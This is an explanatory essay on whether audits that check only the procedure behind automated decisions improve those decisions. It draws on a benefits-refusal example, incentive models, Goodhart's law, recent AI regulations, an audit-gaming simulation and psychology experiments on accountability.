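# Do audits that check only procedure produce paperwork instead of correct automated decisions?

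## What it means to audit the form of an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that software makes, or largely determines through a score or a recommendation. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) lists loan approvals, the choice of taxpayers to audit and visa refusals among the decisions that computers now make. The organisation that uses the software is called its deployer, even if another organisation built it. Many laws require deployers or their suppliers to take certain steps and to keep a record that someone else can check.

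The deployer could be a benefits agency whose software refuses 1,000 claims for housing support in one month and writes the refusal letters. Each letter names the regulation, gives a reason and explains how to appeal. In 200 of them the reason is false. The regulation requires the agency to count income month by month, but the software divides a claimant's yearly earnings by twelve, so it attributes income to seasonal workers in months when they earned nothing. An auditor who checks only that each letter includes the regulation, a reason and appeal instructions would find nothing missing.

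That auditor is carrying out a procedural-only audit, which checks whether the agency took and recorded the required steps but not whether its decisions were correct. An outcome audit compares decisions, or their results, with an independent standard of correctness, usually called ground truth. Here the ground truth is what the regulation entitles each claimant to.

How procedure-only audits affect the decisions themselves is an open question. An agency that expects such an audit may take more care over its cases, so that fewer people wrongly lose money. Or it may work on getting its records to pass without a matching effort on the decisions, which is documentation-satisfying behaviour. The decisions could then be as accurate as before, or less accurate if staff spent time on records that they would have spent on cases.

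### Five things a checker can examine

The easiest thing to check is whether a document exists. An auditor with no knowledge of benefits law can confirm in minutes that the agency has an impact assessment and that every file contains a letter. These checks don't show whether anyone at the agency ever read the impact assessment.

Checking whether staff followed the required steps takes more work, such as whether an official looked at each case the software flagged and whether notice went out before payments stopped. The auditor seldom watches these things happen and relies on logs, the files in which software records its own actions. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite until they bear no relation to what the system did. Careful designers therefore restrict access to logs or send them to a separate machine. Without such protection, an auditor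 can confirm that the log shows the required steps but not that staff took them.

A reviewer can also ask whether the stated reasons are adequate, meaning specific to the case, relevant under the regulation and sufficient, if true, to support the result. This comes closer to checking the substance of the decision, because the reviewer has to understand the regulation. But the reviewer still takes the facts from the file, so a false reason can pass. For example, "Your income in March was above the limit" is an adequate reason for refusing a fruit picker support for March, even if the picker earned nothing that month.

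Aggregate results are rates calculated across many cases, such as the share of claims an agency refuses in each age group. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools, requires one such figure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. These figures describe outcomes but don't necessarily show whether the decisions are correct. For example, an agency could refuse men and women at the same rate and still decide a fifth of the cases in each group wrongly.

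That leaves whether individual decisions are correct. To check this in the benefits case, someone has to obtain the payslips, calculate the income for each month and reapply the regulation. A tribunal does this for one person in a merits appeal, where it decides the case anew. An outcome auditor does it for a sample of cases to estimate an error rate.

A purely procedural audit covers documents, steps and sometimes reasons. It can also cover aggregate results, if the auditor compares them only with one another and not with ground truth. Kroll and colleagues quote a computer science definition under which an auditor evaluates the "conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. Under that definition, an audit checks correctness only if the rules being applied require it, so one has to read each rule to know whether it does.

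### Procedural regularity

*Accountable Algorithms* contains an unusually exact account of what a check on procedure can establish. Its authors, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, define procedural regularity as the condition that an authority made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case. They break this down into four properties that a well-designed system can guarantee:

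- The authority used the same rule for every decision.
- It specified the rule fully, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whose cases would come up.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Where the rule needs random numbers, no interested party controls them.

Publishing the source code would not achieve this, because a claimant who reads the code still cannot tell whether the agency ran it on her case. The group turns to cryptography instead. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency publishes a short string computed from its rule before any claim arrives. Later it shows the rule to an overseer, who recomputes the string to check that nobody has changed the rule. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency convince an outsider that the committed rule produces a given decision, while keeping the rule and the claimant's data secret.

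Suppose the agency holds data x about a claimant and applies the rule f, so that the decision is d = f(x). Let z stand for the claimant's true circumstances and L for what the law prescribes in those circumstances. The decision is correct when d = L(z). An overseer who has verified procedural regularity knows that d = f(x) and that the agency fixed f before it knew who would apply. She does not know whether f matches L, or whether x matches z. In the benefits example, x may be completely accurate, but f is wrong because it divides by twelve, and the agency can prove that it applied f every time.

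Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that whether a procedure rests on sound reasoning is a separate problem. Their main case study, the United States Diversity Visa Lottery, suits the method unusually well because it allocates a limited number of visas by chance among qualified applicants. None of those applicants has a better claim than another, so once the draw is fair, there is no further fact about who should have won. A claim for housing support is different because the regulation determines the correct answer, whether or not the agency finds it.

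The guarantee is still useful after someone discovers an error. If the agency can reproduce all 1,000 refusals from a recorded rule, it can correct the rule, rerun the cases and find the 200 people it owes money. It could not do this if individual officials had each made their own mistakes. But a proof of regularity does not help anyone discover the error in the first place.

The group also proposes tools for some substantive aims, particularly avoiding unjust discrimination. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. In the notation above, the bias can be in x, or in the history that produced x, and inspecting f will not reveal it.

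### Why so many rules ask for procedure

One reason legislators do not simply require automated decisions to be correct is that people often disagree about what the correct decision is. Monthly income is relatively easy to check, because two competent people with the same payslips will reach the same figure. But they may well disagree about whether a medical file shows that a claimant is "unable to work". In that case the auditor's verdict is a second opinion, and it is not obvious that the deployer was wrong.

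Predictions raise a different difficulty. Kroll and colleagues observe that nobody can directly measure an applicant's risk of default, so a lender computes it from proxies such as income and credit history. If the lender puts an applicant's risk at 5% and she defaults, the estimate is not necessarily wrong, since about one in twenty such borrowers should default. The lender can only check the scores in bulk, by seeing whether roughly 5% of the people with that score failed to repay. Even this works only for applicants who got a loan. The refusals are the decisions people complain about, but they can't be tested this way because the rejected applicants never had the chance to repay or default.

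Outcome audits also have limits. Any test covers a finite number of cases, and *Accountable Algorithms* states that no amount of testing can make an observer certain what software would do with an untested input. An auditor who checks individual decisions needs evidence from outside the file and some knowledge of the law, and both cost money.

The other reason is that procedure has value apart from any audit. Part of that value lies in correcting errors. Notice of the reason lets the fruit picker see that the agency has credited her with income she never had, and a hearing lets her bring the payslips. But part of it does not depend on accuracy. Kroll and colleagues trace procedural regularity to the American constitutional principle of due process, under which, as the Supreme Court held in 1894, a person's rights should depend on general rules and not on laws made for her alone. If the agency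 refused a claim correctly, but under a rule that an official invented for that claimant, she would still have a complaint.

Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, accept that procedural safeguards can steer automated decisions towards accuracy and consistency. They object to relying on such safeguards alone, which in their view legitimizes harmful policies and draws attention away from what the policies do. They cite psychological research from the 1980s which found that people's sense of justice depended more on the procedure than on the result. If that holds for automated refusals, claimants who feel fairly treated have gained something real, but some of the 200 who received a courteous, complete and false letter may never appeal. The chapter is mostly an argument about the power of technology companies and states, and the authors do not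 measure how often decisions go wrong under different kinds of check.

### How much a pass tells the auditor

We can quantify how much a procedure-only audit reveals. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 refusals, 200 of which are wrong, now moves from the letters to the full case files. These are more often incomplete than the letters, because staff have to add a signed review and a copy of the evidence and sometimes forget. Say 98% of the files with correct decisions pass the audit, as do 95% of the files with wrong ones.

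| | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | All files | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Pass | 784 | 190 | 974 | 19.5% |
| Fail | 16 | 10 | 26 | 38.5% |

The agency can truthfully announce that 97.4% of its files met the standard. But a claimant whose file passed learns almost nothing about whether her refusal was correct, because the chance that it was wrong falls only from 20% to 19.5%.

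In general, let w be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the pass rate of wrong decisions and b the pass rate of correct ones. The share of wrong decisions among the passes is then wa / (wa + (1 − w)b). When a equals b, this reduces to w, and a pass gives no information about whether a decision is correct. A pass is informative only to the extent that wrong decisions fail more often than correct ones. If only half of the wrong files had passed, the share of errors among the passes would have been 11.3%. A stricter audit does not help by itself. An auditor who failed half of the correct files and half of the wrong ones would leave the share of errors among the passes unchanged.

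There is some reason to expect a and b to be closer together for automated decisions than for human ones. A tired or careless official may both forget the signature and get the sum wrong, so a gap in the file is a sign of a bad decision. Software that fills in a template completes every field whether the sum is right or not. This is a conjecture, but it suggests caution in applying results about human casework to software.

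The number of remaining errors also depends on what the agency does with the 26 failed files. If it reopens them and decides them correctly, it fixes ten errors and 190 remain. If it only adds the missing signatures, all 200 errors remain. All 1,000 files pass in both cases, so the compliance figure is 100% either way. An outcome auditor who decided a random 100 of the original files again would expect to find about 20 errors and, allowing for chance, would usually find between 12 and 28. This would be only a rough estimate of how many decisions are wrong, and it would leave most of the wronged claimants unidentified, but claimants care about whether decisions are right, which the compliance figure doesn't measure.

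### What current rules make the checker examine

Few legal rules are purely procedural. The four below differ in who does the checking and in whether the law also imposes a duty of accuracy.

| Rule | What the checker examines | Does the rule demand accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, assessment by internal control | The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and whether its design process and later monitoring match that documentation | Yes, at an "appropriate" level, which the provider assesses itself |
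| GDPR, Article 22 | No audit. The affected person can obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the decision | Not in the article |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | A federal department answers a questionnaire about a system's risks and safeguards before using it, and the score sets its further duties | Not in the questionnaire score. The surrounding directive requires tests of data for bias and monitoring of outcomes |
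| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor checks whether a developer of very large AI models complied with the Act's safety duties, including its own published framework, and assesses its internal controls | No |

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields concerned. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in those fields, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products already covered by safety law. No deployer has yet had to comply with them, so there is no experience of how the assessment works as a legal requirement.

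For most of the stand-alone systems, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, assesses itself. The German technical association VDE notes that no notified body, the Act's term for an outside certifier, takes part. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, in the 2024 text, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, to examine the technical documentation to judge whether the system complies with the substantive requirements, and to verify that the design process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with the documentation.

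Accuracy is one of those substantive requirements, so the Act does address correctness. The European Union's *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the European Commission's *Article 15*, an official summary, adds that providers must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. The difficulty is in checking compliance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, separates items that a checker can answer with yes or no, such as whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, from items that need judgement in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. The benefits software could satisfy the documentation item by declaring an error rate of 20%. Only the judgement about suitability would stop it, and under internal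 control the provider makes that judgement about its own product.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data-protection law, relies on the affected person rather than an auditor. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions, it generally gives the person a way to challenge the result. A challenge can address whether the decision was correct, but only for people who bring one. The Canadian assessment, part of the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making of 2019, takes place before the first decision, when the department can describe its safeguards but has no decisions to compare with ground truth.

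Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a new and detailed example of a law that requires outside audits, though it addresses catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, rather than decisions on individual claims. It covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, take in over $500 million a year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year and may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the company "substantially complied", on any material deviations and on its internal controls. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls", so a lot will depend on how auditors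 interpret the phrase.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, reads the statute as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to demonstrate that the processes operate as intended. That seems a fair description, and the shift is a real improvement on checking that a document exists. But the auditor still checks only whether the company followed its procedures, and need not form a view on whether it estimated the danger of its models correctly. Although the company writes the framework itself, the framework must describe its approach to using third parties to test its safeguards, which could bring in more substantive evidence.

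### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics who say that procedural audits produce paperwork may mean any of three things, and a study that supports one may provide no evidence about the other two.

People who say that procedural audits produce paperwork may mean that staff put their effort into documents instead of decisions. One can test this claim about behaviour with staff hours, budgets, or records that grow fuller while the decisions behind them stay the same. The claim usually rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. Kroll and colleagues cite the law in connection with consumers who adjust their behaviour to improve a credit score, and a deployer with an audit to pass has the same kind of motive. But a thick file proves little about the decisions. The agency might have hired extra people to fill it, and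 one of them might have noticed a problem while copying out a claimant's earnings.

A much stronger claim is that decisions are less often correct with the audit than with no audit at all. For that to be true, the paperwork has to displace work that would have prevented errors, or passing the audit has to make people less watchful. Testing the claim requires comparing audited decisions with decisions from a time or place without the audit, using the same ground truth for both, because counts of pages or hours don't measure correctness.

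The remaining claim is that decisions are less often correct than they would be under an outcome audit. This can be true even where procedural audits do some good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits agency makes 200 wrong refusals with no audit, 190 with a procedural-only audit and 120 with an outcome audit. The procedural audit may have required a lot of paperwork and made the agency slightly more accurate, but 70 people lose support that an outcome audit would have secured for them. The comparison should hold cost constant, since an outcome audit with five times the budget might do better because of the extra money. Evidence that the agency does worse than it would under an outcome audit gives a legislator a reason to add tests of correctness. A reason to abolish the procedural check would require evidence that the agency does worse with it than with no audit.

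## What incentive models and simulations predict

Modelers assume what each party wants and can observe, then work out how it would behave. Formal models therefore cannot show how often procedural audits go wrong in practice, but they are good for finding the assumption on which a disagreement depends. For example, if one person expects an audit to produce only paperwork and another expects it to make staff more careful, they may differ only over whether good records take time away from cases or help staff decide them.

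### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. In the benefits example, the measure could be how complete a case file is, and the goal could be a correct decision.

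The mildest version is regressional. An imperfect measure contains noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose a regulator scores software suppliers on their files. Half of the variation in scores comes from how well the suppliers decide cases and half from how well their staff write, and both follow a bell curve. If a supplier scores 20 points above average, better decisions will, on average, account for only 10 of those points. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this. But a regulator who picks the top scorer still gets better decisions than one who picks at random, so regressional error is no reason to stop auditing.

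The extremal version of Goodhart's law concerns values outside the observed range. Agencies that write three pages per case may well decide more accurately than agencies that write one, because the extra pages contain the income calculation. If a regulator concludes that more is better and requires thirty pages, staff may paste in standard text that nobody reads. Accuracy rose with length between one page and three, but the regulator can't infer from this that it will keep rising up to thirty.

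In the causal version, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal without anyone acting in bad faith. If the agency installs software that prevents officials from closing a case until they have filled in every field, completeness rises to 100% among careful and careless officials alike. The decisions don't change, but auditors can no longer find bad ones by looking for incomplete files.

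Critics of audits mostly have the adversarial version in mind, in which someone with different aims learns what the regulator measures and works to score well on it. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly legendary scheme in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred the snakes to collect the reward. An agency that earned a bonus for complete files could engage in similar documentation-satisfying behaviour by hiring a clerk to fill the gaps after officials had decided the cases. A regulator could punish this, but punishment would not address the causal version, in which every record is genuine.

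Rewarding a measure may make decisions worse or merely fail to improve them. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. A regulator who rewards the best files loses little if it is almost impossible to produce an excellent file for a terrible decision. If such files are fairly common, they fill the top of the ranking, and the regulator can end up rewarding some of the worst decisions. Software that writes the same polished letter for right and wrong refusals would make such files common.

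### When documentation and accuracy compete

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of how rewarding a measure can do damage. They considered an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. A bonus for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the others, and the employer sometimes does better to pay a fixed wage.

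A version with two kinds of effort is enough to show what this implies for audits. Let d be the effort that the benefits agency puts into documentation, and a the effort it puts into accuracy. The agency chooses both to maximise

bd + ra − (d² + a²)/2 − gda

Here b is the audit reward for each unit of documentation, and r is the agency's own stake in being right, such as avoiding lost appeals. The squared terms make each kind of effort harder as the agency does more of it. The last term describes how the two efforts affect each other. If g is positive, they compete, as when the same officials must fit both into a working day. If g is negative, each makes the other easier, as when an official spots a wrong figure while writing it down.

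The agency adds accuracy effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at a = r − gd. By the same reasoning, d = b − ga. Substituting the expression for d into the one for a gives

a = (r − gb)/(1 − g²)

as long as both efforts are positive and g lies between −1 and 1. The table sets r at 1 and raises the audit reward. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Audit reward b | Documentation if efforts compete (g = 0.5) | Accuracy effort if efforts compete | Documentation if efforts help each other (g = −0.5) | Accuracy effort if efforts help each other |
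|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the efforts compete, raising the reward from 0 to 1.5 cuts accuracy effort by two thirds, and a reward of 2 would eliminate it. When they help each other, the same increase in the reward raises accuracy effort from 1.33 to 2.33. If g were zero, documentation would grow with the reward while accuracy effort stayed at 1. The sign of g therefore determines whether the audit makes the agency more or less careful. Documentation grows in all three cases, so its growth can't be used to infer the sign of g.

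In the model, an outcome audit, which penalises wrong decisions, raises r. With g at 0.5 and an audit reward of 1, raising r from 1 to 1.5 doubles accuracy effort from 0.67 to 1.33 and reduces documentation from 0.67 to 0.33. A procedural audit can also increase accuracy effort where the agency has no stake in being right. If r is zero and g is −0.5, an audit reward of 1 still produces accuracy effort of 0.67, because careful work makes the documentation easier. If g is positive instead, the agency makes no effort to be accurate.

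In a real agency, g probably varies by document. A signature on each file takes time and reveals nothing, whereas writing down how the software calculates monthly income might lead an engineer to notice the division by twelve. Automation also shifts the work of documentation from individual cases to the design of the system. Once someone has written the template, producing another thousand letters takes almost no effort, so the letters neither compete with accuracy nor improve it. Any competition is for the time of the engineers who write the technical documentation and could otherwise be testing the software.

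One limitation is that *a* stands for effort, not correct decisions. An agency may work hard at accuracy and still misread the regulation.

### A supplier that stops at the required minimum

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employee does the work and answers for it, but with automated decisions, one company (the vendor) often writes the software and another organisation (the deployer) uses it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the relationship between them. The vendor chooses how auditable to make its system, through documentation and access, and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer may buy the system only if it meets a required minimum level of auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm, a regulator can penalise the vendor when there is evidence, and both auditability and monitoring make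 evidence more likely.

In equilibrium, the vendor meets the minimum requirement and no more, because going further would cost money and make penalties more likely. The vendor also spends less on preventing harm than would be best for society, unless something else makes penalties likely enough. Burnat and Davidson call this combination proxy compliance.

Lock-in makes the problem worse. A deployer that has built its work around one product cannot credibly threaten to leave, so evidence of a fault is worth less to it and it monitors less. The vendor then faces fewer penalties and prevents less harm. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and society would want the vendor to reduce it to zero. With high switching costs and no independent audit, it falls only to 0.37. Lower switching costs bring it to 0.27. When they add a strong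 independent audit, which can find evidence without the vendor's cooperation, the vendor eliminates the harm. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

In the same model, a higher documentation floor reduces harm, so this result does not formally prove that documentation rules produce only paperwork. If we double the floor in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.4 and leave switching costs high, the model's equations give a probability of harm of about 0.25 instead of 0.37. The vendor does only the minimum in both cases, but the system is safer with the higher floor because better records make it easier to prove that the system did harm.

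Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that documentation helps to generate usable evidence. If it had no effect on the chance of detection, a higher floor would change only the vendor's costs. The second is that the costs of documentation and of preventing harm are separate (g = 0). Documentation therefore cannot displace safety work in this model, so the model can't show whether it does so in practice. Burnat and Davidson do show that a vendor can comply fully and still do much less to prevent harm than it would if penalties followed harm more reliably.

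They consider liability tied directly to harm as one way to achieve that. It gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm even where records are poor, since the penalty no longer depends on evidence that the vendor partly controls. They also warn that outside audits can become ceremonial when the auditor and the company both benefit from appearing rigorous, so who pays the auditor matters too.

### Looking competent to a reviewer

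The models so far assume that the agency or vendor cares about money and penalties, but the people inside it may also care about looking good at their jobs. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studies an expert who wants to appear able and a principal, such as an employer, who tries to judge her. The principal can observe what the expert does or what happens as a result. In this model, observing the action can backfire because the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people would expect an able person to do.

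In an invented example, an official decides claims, 70% of which are invalid. Able officials always judge correctly whether a claim is valid, and weaker ones do so 80% of the time. Neither the official nor her supervisor knows which kind she is, and both think there is a 50% chance that she is able. If she follows her own reading of the evidence, she can expect to be right 90% of the time.

Suppose the supervisor sees only whether an official refused or approved each claim. Among officials who follow the evidence, able ones refuse 70% of claims and weaker ones 62%. A refusal therefore raises the supervisor's estimate of the probability that the official is able, to 53%, and an approval lowers it to 44%. If the official cares only about her reputation, she refuses even when the evidence indicates that the claim is valid. When every official does this, only 70% of decisions are correct, and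 the supervisor can no longer tell able officials from weaker ones because they all act alike. Both effects occur in Prat's model.

The incentive reverses if the supervisor later learns whether each claim was valid. The official then does best by following the evidence, because a correct decision improves her reputation and a mistake proves that she is weak.

Observing an expert's actions does harm only in some cases, and Prat identified a condition on the expert's information that determines which. In the example, the harm arises because able officials refuse more often than weak ones. If half of the claims were valid, both kinds of official would refuse half of them, so a refusal would be no evidence of ability. The 2002 working-paper version also reports that observing actions and observing results can complement each other. Checking steps may therefore help an auditor more if the auditor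 already checks results.

An official who reviews software's recommendations has a reputation to protect. Suppose the auditor's log records each time she overrides the software, and the software is usually right. Able officials will then seldom override it, so she can easily look able by accepting every recommendation. She would be most tempted to accept in unusual cases, where her own reading of the file is most useful. Experiments on process accountability can test this prediction about human reviewers.

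Observing results can also do harm. Fox and Van Weelden write in *Costly transparency* that earlier work had found it could only improve an expert's decisions, but that this conclusion depends on how much harm different mistakes do. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that a claim for housing support is valid. A refusal is more likely to be correct than an approval, but a wrong refusal may make a family lose its home, while a wrong approval costs the agency a few months of support. An official who wants a high share of correct decisions will refuse, although approving would do less expected harm. An outcome audit that counts all errors equally would encourage her to refuse.

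### What a reviewer can learn from a costly explanation

Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, gives a more favourable account of reviewers who look at reasons. In hard look review, American courts examine how well a government agency has explained a regulation instead of deciding for themselves whether the regulation is good. Stephenson argues that a court can learn something from an explanation it does not understand, because the agency would not have spent so much time writing it unless the regulation was worth a lot. Stephenson accepts, for the sake of argument, critics' claims that judges cannot follow the science, that agency lawyers write the explanation after the agency has already decided, and that the writing takes up a great deal of the agency's time.

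He illustrates this with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. A proposed rule will save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number in the range equally likely. OSHA knows the number and considers the rule worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives. The court doesn't know the number and would want at least 18. If OSHA adopts the rule without an explanation, the court can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average. Because this is below 18, the court strikes the rule down.

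Now suppose OSHA submits a detailed record, and the judges can tell that the effort of preparing it offsets, for OSHA, the benefit of saving four lives. OSHA would make that effort only for a rule that saves at least 16 lives. The court infers an average of 18 and upholds the rule. OSHA no longer pursues rules that would save between 12 and 16 lives, all of which a fully informed court would have rejected. Critics call this loss of rules ossification, but in Stephenson's view it may be the purpose of the review. Half of the rules that pass still save only 16 to 18 lives, and a fully informed court would have rejected those too.

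Stephenson's argument assumes that the court can judge from a record's detail and polish roughly how much effort went into it, and that policies worth more to the agency also tend to be worth more to the court. The record is still a useful signal, though a noisier one, if the agency also wants things the court considers irrelevant, such as political credit, but not if the agency wants only those things.

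Both assumptions look weak for a deployer that uses software to refuse claims. A long, specific letter from a template takes no more effort than a short one, so its length doesn't show how strongly the agency believes in that refusal. Stephenson argues that an agency gains no lasting advantage from learning to write good records with less effort, since courts notice and demand better ones. This correction works only if better records take more effort than worse ones, so demanding fifty pages will not restore the signal if a language model can produce fifty as easily as five.

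An agency that saves money on every refusal may value its software most when the software refuses too many people. If the agency pays for an expensive impact assessment, that shows it wants the system, but it could want it for the savings rather than the accuracy. The same spending would be more reliable evidence of accuracy from a deployer that loses money when its decisions are wrong, such as a lender that has to absorb the losses on bad loans.

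The agency in Stephenson's model can also abandon a weak rule, whereas a benefits agency has to decide every claim. A burdensome record could still screen the benefits agency's decisions if the law required one only for refusals, because the agency could avoid the burden by paying the claim. It would drop the refusals it valued least, and claimants would benefit if these were mostly the doubtful ones.

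Prat and Stephenson differ mainly in what they assume decision-makers want and what they must give up to get it. Prat's expert wants to look able, and a weak expert can imitate an able one without giving anything up, so watching her teaches the principal little. Stephenson's agency wants the regulation itself and must spend resources to defend it. The record it produces is informative because it would not spend those resources on a weak regulation. A demand for reasons is therefore more likely to improve decisions if giving them takes more resources than a weak decision is worth to the decision-maker, and less likely to if anyone can easily supply acceptable reasons for any decision.

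Neither of them relies on the idea that writing reasons directly improves a decision. Stephenson's main analysis assumes that preparing the record leaves the regulation unchanged, although he notes that preparing it might improve the regulation. In the two-effort model, g would be negative if, for example, explaining a refusal helped an official find an error. That benefit would be in addition to any signal.

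### Repeated audits of a reported figure

The models above treat an audit as a single event. In practice a deployer may report the same figure every few months, and an auditor checks some of the reports. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated this arrangement over 12 half-yearly reporting periods. The true figure drifts slightly between periods. In each period a company reports the figure and the number of cases behind it. When the auditor checks a report, the simulation provides the true figure for comparison.

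The auditor accepts a report if the difference between the reported and true figures is small enough to be chance. With a reported rate p based on n cases, and no extra tolerance, the largest acceptable difference is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a reported rate of 0.5, this comes to about 0.03 for 1,000 cases and 0.10 for 100. A company that overstates its figure by 0.05 fails the check if it reports on 1,000 cases but passes if it reports on 100. The rule is meant to be fair to small samples, but it also gives the company a reason to choose a small sample. Suppose the benefits agency is right in 80% of its refusals and claims 85%. The auditor would accept a difference of about 2 percentage points if the claim were based on 1,000 cases, and about 7 points if it were based on 100.

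The other weakness is that if a company knows which periods the auditor will check, it can report honestly in those and overstate the figure in the rest. Burnat and Davidson tested several company strategies, including these two, against different audit designs. Each overstatement in the table is 0.05.

| Audit design | Overstates in every period, 1,000 cases | Overstates in every period, 100 cases | Overstates only in periods it knows are unaudited |
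|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| An audit every third period | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Audits in random periods, announced in advance | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| An audit every third period, with a minimum of 500 cases | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Two scheduled audits, and one every period after a suspicious gap | Caught | Missed | Missed |

A minimum sample size solved the problem of thin samples at the first audit. But it also fails an honest deployer that has only 200 cases, so a regulator would need a way to tell a small office from one that leaves cases out. Extra audits after a suspicious gap did not catch the company with thin samples, because each new audit applied the same generous margin. For the company that always overstated on 1,000 cases, the extra audits reduced the number of unchecked reports to four, from eight with an audit every third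 period.

Under every design in the table, the auditor failed to catch the company that knew the schedule. Random timing made no difference as long as the auditor announced the dates in advance. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the company could no longer rely on knowing the schedule. They tested two other strategies, overstating in every period and guessing the dates, and the auditor caught both in all 30 runs. A company that doesn't know the dates might try something else, so the result does not show that secrecy always works.

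Stricter checks also produce false alarms. An honest company whose figures varied only by chance failed at least one of four audits in 16.5% of runs. A standard statistical correction for repeated testing reduced this to 4%. But with the correction, the auditor took an average of 4.2 periods, up from 2.7, to catch a company that calculated its figure in five defensible ways and reported the most flattering one.

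This auditor knows the true figure, so the simulation is about weaknesses in a kind of outcome audit. A procedure-only auditor who confirmed that all 12 reports had arrived on time would have passed all of these companies. Real auditors rarely know the exact figure, so they would probably do worse than the simulated one. Burnat and Davidson did not fit the simulation to real firms. They also gave the companies no costs or rewards, so the results show which tactics would succeed against which audits, but not how many deployers would find them worth using.

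## Experiments that judge people by their process or by their results

Prat's model predicts what experts would do if they wanted to look competent. Psychologists test such predictions by telling people what an evaluator will judge them on. In the standard experiment, volunteers make a series of judgments for which the researcher has the right answers, such as guesses about other people's attitudes. The researcher tells some volunteers that they will have to explain how they reached their judgments (process accountability) and others that they will have to answer for how accurate they were (outcome accountability). The researcher then scores everyone for accuracy.

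A well-designed experiment also has a control group that is held accountable for neither process nor outcome. Without one, if the process group does better than the outcome group, researchers can't tell whether process accountability improved performance or outcome accountability worsened it.

### Short laboratory tasks

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), reports that most laboratory studies favour process accountability. The usual explanation is that people who expect to explain their reasoning examine the evidence more thoroughly, while a demand for accurate answers puts people under stress without telling them how to be accurate.

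In experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people who had to explain their procedure used more of the information in front of them, which helped only when the information was relevant. People held accountable for outcomes made noisier judgments. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process accountability did not raise overall accuracy in either of the 1996 experiments. It improved calibration in one, meaning that events people gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. In the other, it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't.

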